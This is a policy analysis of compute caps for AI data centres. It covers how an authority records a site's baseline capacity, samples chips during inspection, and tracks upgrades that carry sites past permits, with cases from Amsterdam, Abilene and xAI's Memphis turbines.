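A scheduled rise lets an owner and its lenders plan the next hall. But it commits the authority to more capacity before anyone knows what chips or algorithms will exist, and algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of the increase. An authority that offers a schedule could make each increase lapse unless it confirms that increase shortly before the scheduled date.

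The ceiling can hold the permitted ability steady only if it falls over time and the authority guesses the rate correctly. A falling ceiling is also very expensive for the owner. At the lower rate, the example site could keep about 7,900 of its 71,000 H100s after two years and 2,600 after three. Those 2,600 would draw less than 4 MW. Satellites don't reliably find data centers that small, so hidden sites large enough to matter would be harder to detect.

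A better arrangement is to keep the ceiling on installed capacity fixed and lower the limit on total training FLOP. The owner would keep its chips and could still run existing models on them. Barnett likewise argues that a training threshold must come down once developers can train dangerous models below it. The drawback is that the authority would have to verify what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

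It also matters who can change the level. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. That protects both countries from a sudden loosening. But as algorithms improve, the threshold has to fall to stay equally strict, and a single veto could prevent that. The draft would be more robust if the threshold fell every year by default and both countries had to agree to stop the reduction. For a single site, the equivalent default is to keep the ceiling fixed unless the owner justifies raising it.

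### The case for a cap and the objections to it

The main argument for acting before a dangerous model exists is that containing one afterwards would be much harder. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on only a few. The weights of the leading open models, the files that hold their parameters, total about 1 TB, and nobody can reliably prove to another country that every copy is gone. Limiting large clusters therefore targets the stage of development that is easiest to observe. Barnett recommends acting early because there may be no clear warning before it is too late.

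This argument holds only while training dangerous abilities requires large clusters, and the likelihood of catastrophe remains disputed. Scher and colleagues cite surveys in which many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, but these figures are only judgements. The two papers also don't support the argument independently, because both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Barnett is an author of both.

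Critics of a cap can point to competition with China, and Scher and colleagues accept much of this objection. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so they want a joint agreement. Export controls could give the United States somewhat more time. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the November rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would then delay it by five to six months, if the relation holds. ChinaTalk calls its estimates of China's compute illustrative, and the gap in what models can do is probably narrower than the gap in compute. A strict US cap lasting several years would need China's agreement, but a cap on one site would not if the developer can build elsewhere, because the national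 total would barely change.

That possibility is itself an objection, because developers may relocate. Similarly, after the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review. The November rule partly addresses this, because it applies to the chips and the customer no matter which foreign country the data center is in. But ChinaTalk reports that the rule does not currently cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia. A state moratorium is much easier to avoid, since a developer only has to build in another state.

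Lost benefits are a stronger objection to a capacity cap than to a training limit. The treaty draft would let existing models keep running and would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A cap on chips would restrict a hospital's use of AI as much as it would new training runs, unless the authority made similar exceptions. Better software would offset some of the loss by letting the same chips serve more people, although these efficiency gains also weaken the cap. Barnett adds that waiting has a downside too, because the more society depends on AI, the harder it will be to restrict later.

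Of the objections to a cap, the weak link between compute and danger most limits what it can achieve. Scher and colleagues reply that they would rather limit abilities directly, but compute is the available proxy because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. To stop better algorithms from eroding the limit, they would also restrict research on more capable general AI, although they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Few governments are likely to go that far. Without such restrictions, a constant cap can delay a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it permanently.

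### Where governments and developers stood in late 2026

The US government was restricting foreign access to American chips while encouraging growth at home. In announcing the November rule, BIS said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". President Trump warned the same month against slowing data center construction. The newsletter ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. It reports that a week after the rule's release, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over chip diversion and espionage.

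China had not agreed to limit its compute either. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but holding talks does not limit either country's compute. Scher and colleagues had judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt development.

The laboratories disagreed about whether to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company can support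 pacing without supporting a compute cap, because evaluators can examine models without limiting the number of chips, and companies could coordinate by delaying releases or training runs while their data centers keep growing.

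## Recording the baseline

An authority that caps a site at its present capacity needs a reliable record of the computing capacity it contains on a stated date. This record is the baseline, and the authority measures later changes against it. The owner supplies the first version in a declaration, and inspectors then check a sample of it. Most of this procedure is still a proposal, though parts of it have precedents in arms control and export law.

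### What the owner declares

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each country to submit a register of its AI chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and network links, along with serial numbers where available. An authority responsible for a single site could follow this detailed model, but it needs a few more entries because it also has to judge how the site could grow.

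| Entry | What the owner records | Why the authority needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | The day to which every figure applies | Later arrivals count as growth |
| Site boundary | Buildings, grid connections, linked sites | Chips next door could otherwise escape the count |
| Installed chips | Maker, model, serial number, rack position | Gives total TPP and memory bandwidth |
| Spares and broken chips | The same details, with storage location | The owner could install spares within days |
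| Chips on order | Model, quantity, delivery date | Shows what the next stage will hold |
| Power and cooling | Rated capacity and current load of each hall | Shows how much equipment would fit without construction |
| Network links | Speeds within the site and to other sites | Shows which chips can work as one system |
| Owners and users | Chip owners, parent companies, main customers | Shows who is responsible for each chip |

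If the authority announces a cut-off date in advance, owners have a reason to install as many chips as they can before then. The authority can avoid this by choosing a date no later than the announcement and giving owners some months to prepare the paperwork. Delivery notes and meter readings would show roughly what was in place on the cut-off date.

The boundary of a site is harder to define. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a location, work on the same tasks over a network, or have more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between their servers. They chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. Two data centers would often exceed it through their ordinary connections, so it is a poor test of whether they are one site. The owner should instead list every link to another data center with its speed. The authority could then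 apply the November 2026 US rule's test for linked sites.

Spares can add up to a lot of capacity. If the example site keeps 2 percent of its 71,000 H100s in a storeroom, those 1,420 chips have a combined TPP of about 22 million, nearly twice the US licence trigger for restricted customers. The treaty draft would also count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and keep using them.

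In a colocation data center, the operator provides space and power and tenants bring their own chips, so the operator may not know which chips are in the building. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, notes in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that such operators may also know little about who uses the computing capacity. Tenants should therefore declare their own chips, and the operator should declare the power, cooling and floor space.

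### Permitted, installed or operating capacity

"The capacity of a site" can mean the maximum its permit allows, the equipment installed there, or the part of that equipment in operation. The three were the same for the example site once the owner had filled both halls and switched everything on. They would differ if the cut-off date came earlier, when the first hall was full, the second was empty, and technicians were still testing a fifth of the installed chips.

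| Meaning of baseline | H100s | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum (100 MW) | 71,000 | 1.12 billion |
| Installed capacity | 35,500 | 562 million |
| Capacity in operation | 28,400 | 449 million |

If the authority reviews only growth beyond the baseline, setting the baseline at the permitted maximum lets the owner add 35,500 H100s and double the site's computing capacity without a review. The original approval may have covered the electricity and water use of a 100 MW site, but nobody would assess the computing power that the second hall adds.

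The gap is wider if the permit is stated only in megawatts. If the second hall used hardware as efficient as Lake Mariner's, the site would hold almost three times the computing capacity that was installed on the cut-off date.

Malaysia shows how large unused permissions can become. It has approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW on completion, but only 55 were operating in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026), put the pipeline with secured electricity supply at 12.3 GW. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures how much computing equipment is running. A national baseline based on approvals would count the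 62 unfinished projects at their full planned size before they are completed.

The Malaysian government also plans to charge data centers for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. A site that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW would pay for all 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The charge is meant to discourage operators from reserving power one to three years before they need it. It would make spare capacity expensive to hold, but owners who can afford it could still keep that capacity for later expansion.

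Capacity in operation has the opposite problem, because the owner in this example would need a review to switch on 7,100 chips it already has. The figure also changes with repairs and customer demand, and an owner who expected a count could raise it by running all its chips that day.

Installed capacity is the best baseline because inspectors can count it and it changes only when equipment arrives or leaves. The authority should also record the other two figures, since the difference between permitted and installed capacity shows how much growth the owner may expect. An owner who borrowed money to build a permitted second hall will object that the authority is taking back part of a valid permit. The authority could respond by letting the owner finish the building but treating the second hall as a separate stage that needs its own permission.

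### Chip registries and existing reporting duties

A chip registry combines the declarations from many sites and keeps them current. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A technical body would have to approve each move, and inspectors could watch it. A shared registry can reveal errors that a single site's list would not show, such as the same serial number listed at two addresses.

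Arms control treaties have used similar records. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty supplied inventories of their largest warships, with tonnages, and agreed to notify one another when they replaced a ship. The precedent shows that rivals will sometimes exchange inventories, but not that a chip registry would be accurate, because chips are far harder to count than warships.

Scher and colleagues also consider introducing the registry in stages, by data center size. Data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be declared within ten days, and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would match the order in which intelligence services can find them, but it would also give states more time to hide smaller clusters.

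Some existing reporting duties produce part of the necessary data. The November 2026 US rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. National Law Review's list of what those reports contain includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, but not serial numbers. The reports record what an exporter sent, which may differ from what the recipient installed.

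An earlier US programme for approving foreign data centers required more information about the site itself. Applicants had to describe their network architecture, service providers, supply chain and rules on physical access, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS abolished the programme in November 2026.

Malaysia's planned disclosure duty would come closer to a national baseline. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centers would have to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of GPUs they bring into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). They would also have to report their electricity consumption. The duty was not yet in force in late November. The Straits Times reported that the government expected to put a data center bill before Parliament in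 2027, and that the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China.

The duty will cover only GPUs that are subject to US export controls, so a site could add other AI chips without reporting them. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the minister also did not say whether operators would have to report GPU models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. Without knowing the GPU models, the government could not convert a number of GPUs into TPP. Power figures for a whole site would not make up for the missing information, partly because chips don't always draw their rated power.

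Import figures could still help if the government combined them with export records. Malaysia introduced requirements on the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips in July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Imports minus exports would give the change in the country's stock of these chips. Chips that arrived before the new law would need a separate declaration.

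### The first inspection

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology way to locate chips, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras. The cameras are mainly there to show that declared chips do not leave. Inspectors could start now, but only if the owner or its government lets them in.

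The example site has about 8,900 servers with eight chips each. Inspectors could count all the servers, but reading the roughly 71,000 chip serial numbers would take much longer because the chips are inside the servers. The servers' software can report the numbers, but the owner controls that software. It is more practical for inspectors to choose entries at random from the declaration, open the corresponding servers and compare each chip with its entry.

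Suppose a share p of the entries is wrong, for example because the chip is missing or is a faster model. Each random check then has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a correct entry, so

chance that n checks find nothing wrong ≈ (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance that 299 random checks find none of them is 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

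| Share of entries wrong | H100s affected at the example site | Checks for a 95 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7,100 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 710 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 71 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share that is wrong and hardly at all on the size of the site, so sampling takes little work even at very large data centers. However, the same 299 checks allow a larger absolute error at a larger site. At the example site, 1 percent is 710 H100s, close to the US licence trigger.

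The formula assumes that the inspectors choose at random. They must choose after the owner has submitted the list, or the owner could prepare the servers they will check. They also can't save time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers and counting the result as about 300 independent checks. If the owner has replaced whole servers, this amounts to only 38 checks, and the chance of finding a 1 percent discrepancy falls to about 32 percent.

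A second assumption is that the list is complete. A sample from the list can't include a chip that isn't on it, so inspectors should also pick random rack positions in the halls and check that the chips there are listed. This can expose undeclared chips inside the site, but finding capacity elsewhere takes other methods.

The calculation also assumes that each check identifies the chip correctly. If a false label or altered software deceives them half the time, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299 for the same assurance. Opening the server makes deception harder, but an inspector still needs a trustworthy manufacturer's record to compare with the chip.

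A single wrong entry may be a typing error, so the inspectors should investigate it and enlarge the sample before accusing the owner of anything. Once they have resolved the differences, the owner and the authority can sign the corrected list as the baseline.

### Who may see the record

A baseline needs much less confidential information than a check on how the chips are used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) are concerned above all with protecting models, data and code, none of which appear in a hardware list. But competitors can learn from the list how fast a company is growing and who its customers are. Tan says most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and calls for a secure reporting channel that lets the authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercial information.

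The authority could publish each site's cap and total installed capacity, and restrict serial numbers, floor plans, orders and customers' names to the officials and inspectors who need them. Outsiders could then compare the published totals with satellite estimates. The confidential records would need strong protection because a national registry would hold the location of every large cluster. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can leak sensitive information and concentrate power, and they would limit it to large-scale computing partly for that reason.

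Cryptography can reduce how much the inspectors see. On the cut-off date, the owner could give them a hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. With a suitable arrangement of hashes, the owner could later reveal only the 299 sampled entries and prove that each was in the original list. But it would be hard to detect the same chip at two sites using a registry that held only hashes, and a hash is not evidence that the original list was true.

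Military sites are the hardest case. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms in a classified agreement under the 1991 START I treaty, so governments can disclose sites to a rival while keeping them secret from the public. A government may still hesitate to disclose its data centers this way. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in declared, consolidated sites because other countries could disable them more easily if a government broke the AI treaty, but this also gives a military a strong reason to keep its sites off the list.

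Chips that report their own location could eventually help because, as Scher and Thiergart note, they might reveal only the general area. These chips would need better protection against tampering than current ones have. Until then, a government could let specially cleared inspectors check military sites and report only the total capacity to other countries. Leaving military sites out of the baseline would be simpler, but a government could then move chips from a capped civilian site to an uncounted military one.

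## How upgrades carry an approved site past its baseline

A site keeps changing after the owner and the authority have signed its baseline. The owner can buy faster chips, improve the cooling, bring in more electricity, add a hall or connect the site to another one, any of which can raise computing capacity. Each unit of measurement reflects only some of these changes, so a refit can break a permit written in one unit and still comply with a permit written in another.

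### Newer chips on the same electricity

The largest increase comes from refitting existing halls, which needs no new building or extra power. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* describes two data center buildings under construction in Abilene, Texas, and projects that by late 2027 they will hold 1,481,000 H100-equivalents on 672 MW of IT power, or about 2,200 per megawatt. If the owner of the example site refitted both halls to reach the same capacity per megawatt, the site would run about 220,000 H100-equivalents on its 100 MW, about three times the original 71,000.

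Analysts define the H100-equivalent in more than one way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit operations, while AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, compares them by TPP. The Abilene figures follow the 8-bit definition. Epoch AI projects 2.93 × 10<sup>21</sup> 8-bit operations per second at Abilene, and dividing that by the site's 1,481,000 H100-equivalents gives 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the H100's 8-bit speed.

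The two definitions give different results for a chip that is especially fast at 4 bits, because TPP is the highest value across bit lengths. If the chip's 4-bit speed were three times its 8-bit speed, its TPP would be 50 percent higher than the 8-bit figure implies (3 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5). The refitted site would therefore have at least 3.5 billion TPP, and possibly much more, against a cap of 1.12 billion.

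Hardware already running elsewhere would give smaller increases. The table below applies the density of three other sites to the example site, treating Epoch AI's power figures as IT power.

| Chips | Where the density comes from | H100-equivalents per MW | Example site at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Baseline, at 1.4 kW per chip | 710 | 71,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | Meta's site at Aiken | 1,140 | 114,000 |
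| Google TPU v7 | Lake Mariner | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Abilene expansion, projected | 2,200 | 220,000 |

The factor of three may be too high. The Abilene buildings contain no chips yet, so their density is a projection. The factor also depends on how much power the old chips needed. If an H100 needs only 1 kW, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, the example site would start with 100,000 H100s and the refit would multiply its capacity by 2.2.

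Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40 percent a year. An owner who always had the latest chips could then raise capacity on fixed power as follows:

capacity after t years = baseline × 1.4<sup>t</sup>

At 40% a year, efficiency almost doubles in two years and reaches 5.4 times its starting level in five. The Abilene projection is below that trend, since the buildings are planned to open about five years after the H100's release. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measured the trend at 16-bit precision and divided a chip's speed by the power of the chip alone. A data center must also power the rest of the server and the network, which may not improve as quickly, and this may be one reason for the difference. An authority that wants to know how far a power limit will let a site grow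 should therefore look at the density of whole sites.

A site's chip count can fall while its computing capacity rises, so a limit on the number of chips may not catch an upgrade. At Aiken, 58,300 B300s use 129 MW, so 100 MW would run about 45,000 of them. The example site would then have 36 percent fewer chips than at the start but 60 percent more computing capacity. Computing power can also grow faster than chip numbers in sales. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips through the supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 percent in number in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

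This kind of refit shows up in TPP and FLOP/s, and usually in memory bandwidth too, because newer chips tend to have faster memory. The physical signs are deliveries of new chips, old chips leaving the site, and a dip in each hall's load while technicians work there, after which the meter returns to its old reading. An outside estimate based on power can miss the change, as at Wuhu. In October 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which chips would go into a site at Cedar Rapids and cut its projection for the site by 39 percent, from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents, while recording no change in the site's power.

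### Cooling, denser racks and idle capacity

Better cooling can free more power for chips than the 9 MW in the earlier example. According to Epoch AI, a data center's total power is 20 to 50 percent above its IT power. At the top of that range, the example site would need 150 MW from the grid. Cutting the overhead to 20 percent would free 25 MW for computing, enough for about 18,000 more H100s, or 55,000 H100-equivalents at the Abilene density. The increase would show only on the meter for the computing halls, though new chillers or pipework may be visible from outside.

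Denser racks matter most where a permit limits buildings or floor area. Elon Musk said in July 2026 that a new building for his company's Colossus data centers would hold 220,000 GB300 processors, as many as an existing one, in a "much denser configuration", according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). If the owner of the example site could fit all 71,000 H100s into one hall, the other could take more chips as soon as power was available. The site would still have two halls, but the number of chips, TPP and IT power would all rise once the new racks were running. Inspectors would see heavier racks and liquid cooling.

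Epoch AI also estimates that a site's average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An owner could install more chips than the supply can run at full speed and use software to keep the total draw under 100 MW. The extra chips would raise the site's TPP, which counts a chip's rated speed whether or not the chip is busy. An owner could instead keep the existing chips busier. Raising the average from 60 to 80 percent might give up to a third more computation without changing anything in the baseline, and the only sign would be a steadier load on the meter.

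### Memory, networks and software

Replacing H100s with H200s raises memory bandwidth but not TPP. It is the hardest hardware upgrade to spot from outside because the number of chips and their power draw stay the same. The main evidence is the model names on the delivery notes and on the chips.

Faster networks change neither half of the recommended cap. Musk said in his post that the new Colossus building would have 800 Gbit/s adapters, twice as fast as those at the example site. Fitting these throughout the example site would double its network bandwidth to about 57,000 Tbit/s. Training speed would increase much less. If the chips spend a fifth of each training step waiting for data from one another, doubling the network speed would halve the wait, so the step would take 90 percent as long and training would run 11 percent faster. Orders for adapters and switches, and days of recabling,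 would reveal the upgrade.

Lower-precision arithmetic can have a larger effect without any delivery. A developer who moves a training run from 16 to 8 bits can get up to twice as many calculations from the same H100s, provided the model still learns well with less precise numbers. The chips' rated TPP stays the same. A count of total FLOP would include the extra operations, but it wouldn't reflect better algorithms that reach the same ability with fewer operations. Outsiders might notice only that the developer's service had become faster or cheaper, which could have other causes.

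### More power, more buildings and linked sites

On-site generators let an owner add power without waiting for the grid. The 27 gas turbines in a lawsuit against Musk's company xAI, described below, have an alleged combined capacity of 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. One turbine of that size could run about 13,000 more H100s at the example site if the cooling could keep up. The utility's meter wouldn't record that electricity, but a meter on the halls would. Turbines are easy to find, though, because they are hot, loud and visible from the air, and they usually need a gas supply and an air permit.

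A further phase of construction is the most visible way for a site to grow past its baseline, but the authority has to decide which site the new phase belongs to. Epoch AI reports that the Abilene expansion began as an extension of Stargate Abilene for OpenAI and Oracle, drew reported interest from Nvidia and Meta, and ended up with Microsoft. Stargate Abilene has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 MW, and the expansion would add 145 percent to that computing capacity and 82 percent to that power. If a limit applied to the whole campus, all of this would count as growth, but if it applied to each owner separately, the expansion would be a new site with its own baseline.

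Announced plans also grow before anyone installs a chip. Monroe County, Georgia, approved rezoning for the Rumble Technology Park in November 2024 as part of a 948-acre site with up to 12 buildings and 1.12 GW of power. The developer later proposed another 300 acres, according to New Project Media's *Cloverleaf Infrastructure proposes 300-acre expansion of 1.12 GW data center campus*. The county's approval governed land use and set no limit on compute, and the request for more land did not breach it. The developer said the extra land would spread the buildings out and reduce damage to wetlands, and it is unclear whether the site's power will change. The timetable is a bigger problem for predicting the site's computing capacity, because the developer expects to finish in December 2038, 14 years after the rezoning.

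Dutch environmental advisers tried to deal with this problem in a different case, Microsoft's expansion at Middenmeer. In March 2026, Commissie mer's *Beschrijf stroomgebruik en onderzoek gevolgen voor omgeving van nieuwe datacenters Microsoft* (2026) advised that if a further expansion was already clearly necessary, the project's environmental report should cover it now, for instance as a scenario, so that its effects weren't overlooked. The advice concerns energy, water, noise, landscape and nature, but the same approach would work equally well for compute.

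Linking two copies of the example site would make 2.24 billion TPP available for one training run, but this would count as an increase only under a rule that adds together the capacity of linked sites. The signs of such a link are new fibre, larger routers and heavy, regular traffic between the two sites. Training across the link would be somewhat less efficient, so the pair might train less than twice as fast as one site.

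An owner can also switch chips from inference to training. Suppose the example site uses 20 percent of its H100s for training. At the same 40 percent utilisation as before, a 100-day run on those chips uses about 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the owner raises the share to 80 percent, a run of the same length uses 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would have exceeded the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Installed capacity stays the same, whichever hardware unit is used to measure it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* likewise separates its estimates of compute used for research, training and inference from its figures on chip ownership. Evidence of a switch would have to come from job records, the pattern of traffic between servers, or a fall in the number of users the site serves.

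| Route | Units that change | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Newer chips, same power | TPP, FLOP/s, usually memory bandwidth | Deliveries, removed chips, a dip in load |
| Better cooling | IT power, then TPP and chip count | Cooling equipment, higher load in the halls |
| Denser racks | TPP and chip count | Heavier racks, liquid cooling |
| Faster memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip model names |
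| Faster network | Network bandwidth | New adapters, switches and cables |
| Lower precision | Total FLOP | Software records |
| More efficient algorithms | None | Possibly faster or cheaper service |
| On-site power | IT power, then TPP and chip count | Turbines, heat, noise, permit filings |
| Further phases | All hardware units, if the limit covers the whole campus | Construction |
| Linked sites | TPP, only if the authority adds the sites together | Fibre and traffic between sites |
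| Inference to training | Total training FLOP | Job records, network traffic |

### How small increases add up

Many permits let an owner make minor changes without asking. Suppose the owner of the example site must notify the authority of any increase of 10 percent or more over the capacity it has at the time. It decides to refit the site with hardware as dense as Abilene's, a little at a time. Each refitted megawatt adds about 1,490 H100-equivalents, so refitting 4.5 MW raises the site's capacity by 9.5 percent, and no notice is due. The next increase starts from the higher figure. After n increases of a share r,

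capacity = baseline × (1 + r)<sup>n</sup>

| Increases of 9.5 percent | H100-equivalents | Multiple of baseline | Power refitted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71,000 | 1.0 | 0 MW |
| 1 | 77,700 | 1.1 | 4.5 MW |
| 4 | 102,000 | 1.4 | 21 MW |
| 8 | 147,000 | 2.1 | 51 MW |
| 12 | 211,000 | 3.0 | 94 MW |

If the owner made one increase per quarter, they would triple the site's capacity in three years without sending a notice. The twelfth increase would add about 18,000 H100-equivalents, which is 26 percent of the site's starting capacity but only 9.5 percent of its capacity just before that increase.

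Compounding explains only part of this growth, because twelve increases of 9.5 percent of the original capacity would still bring the site to 2.1 times its baseline. The rule's main fault is that nobody adds the increases together. If the authority measured each change from the signed baseline, the second increase would bring the total to 19.9 percent and the owner would have to give notice. The same choice between a moving and a fixed reference point arose in older agreements and permit systems.

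Splitting the review between offices has a similar effect. Suppose one office tracks the number of chips and another approves new models. If the owner installs 9 percent more chips and the average chip becomes 9 percent faster, neither office sees a change as large as 10 percent, but TPP rises by about 19 percent.

A percentage threshold also allows much larger increases at larger sites. A 9.5 percent increase at Stargate Abilene would add about 97,000 H100-equivalents, more than the example site has in total. The authority could also set a fixed threshold in TPP that applies to sites of any size.

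### Why operators upgrade

An operator has good reasons to replace working chips even when it isn't trying to get around a limit. At the Abilene density, the example site could supply its original 71,000 H100-equivalents from 32 MW, which would save about 600 GWh of electricity a year if the site ran continuously. New AI chips also give buyers more performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates rose by about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

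Operators rarely use the savings to cut their electricity bills. Demand for compute has grown faster than efficiency, according to Epoch AI, and the power required to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a developer that kept its 2024 hardware would have a shrinking share of total AI computing power as competitors expanded.

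Getting more electricity also takes a long time. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* cites an Oak Ridge report that gives a wait of more than five years for some large gas turbines. An owner with a working grid connection can avoid that wait by getting more computing from the power it already has. A refit may also be better for the neighbours than a new site, since it needs no more land or electricity.

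For these reasons an authority shouldn't treat every upgrade as an attempt at evasion. But a cap in TPP removes much of the reward for upgrading. The owner could refit 32 MW and stay within the limit, but would then have 68 MW of paid-for capacity that it couldn't use for AI chips. It would probably soon apply to use that capacity.

### Lawful growth and breach

An owner who does what a permit allows hasn't breached it, even if the result would have surprised the officials who signed it. At the example site, the Abilene-style refit would be lawful under a limit of 100 MW of IT power or two halls. It would also be lawful under a limit of 71,000 chips if the new hardware used no more than that. It would breach the cap of 1.12 billion TPP as soon as the total exceeded it. Under the first three limits, the authority could change the rule for the future but would have no violation to punish.

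Most real limits on data centers are of the first type. A zoning plan in the Dutch province of Noord-Holland allows data centers a maximum capacity of 550 MVA, according to a document from the province. The MVA is a unit of electrical capacity close to the megawatt. Owners could install chips three times as efficient without using more of that allowance.

### Three towers in Amsterdam

A data center project in Amsterdam's western port area is a well-known example of how a developer can stay outside a size limit. The British company Pure DC is building three 85-metre towers there, and Microsoft will be the only tenant. In January 2026, DutchNews.nl's *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* reported that the project could go ahead despite a national ban on new "hyperscale" data centers. The province had said that the "three separate data centres" did not meet the criteria.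 Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* attributed this to how the developer had divided the permit application.

The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (2026), which contains the housing minister's answers to members of parliament, gives the government's different account. The building permit dates from 6 November 2020, more than a year before the national ban, and the province granted an environmental permit for each tower on 15 July 2025. The ban covers only data centers that have *both* more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a grid connection of 70 MW or more. Each tower has a 33 MW connection, for a total of 99 MW, but the three towers have only 2.2 hectares of floor area combined. The minister said that the split into three towers made no difference, because a single building with the same floor area and power would also have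 been legal.

This explanation is more convincing than the press version because it follows from the two criteria. Splitting would matter if the rule had only the 70 MW test, since three 33 MW towers would each pass even though their combined 99 MW would fail. But the rule also has a floor area test, and that decided the case. A data center exactly at both thresholds would have 7 MW per hectare, while the Amsterdam towers have 45. At that density, a site just under 10 hectares could have a connection of almost 450 MW and still fall outside the ban.

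The ban limits floor area and electrical connections but not compute. The towers' connection is close in size to the example site's, yet the minister said that customers have no duty to tell the Dutch authorities what they use a data center for. The growth was lawful because the ban does not cover this type of building. The minister confirmed that an application made today would still fall outside the ban, and the cabinet is studying whether it needs further policy. An appeal against the environmental permits was still pending in April 2026.

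### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The dispute over xAI's turbines is about air pollution. The Clean Air Act requires permits for many sources of pollution, and it applies to the turbines regardless of how many chips they power. But the turbines let the company run its data centers before it had permits for all of its generators, so the case shows how a company can use on-site power before all of it is approved.

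xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary, announced its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis in June 2024 and began installing turbines shortly afterwards. The fullest timeline is in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, whose authors represent the company's opponents in court. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 in operation.

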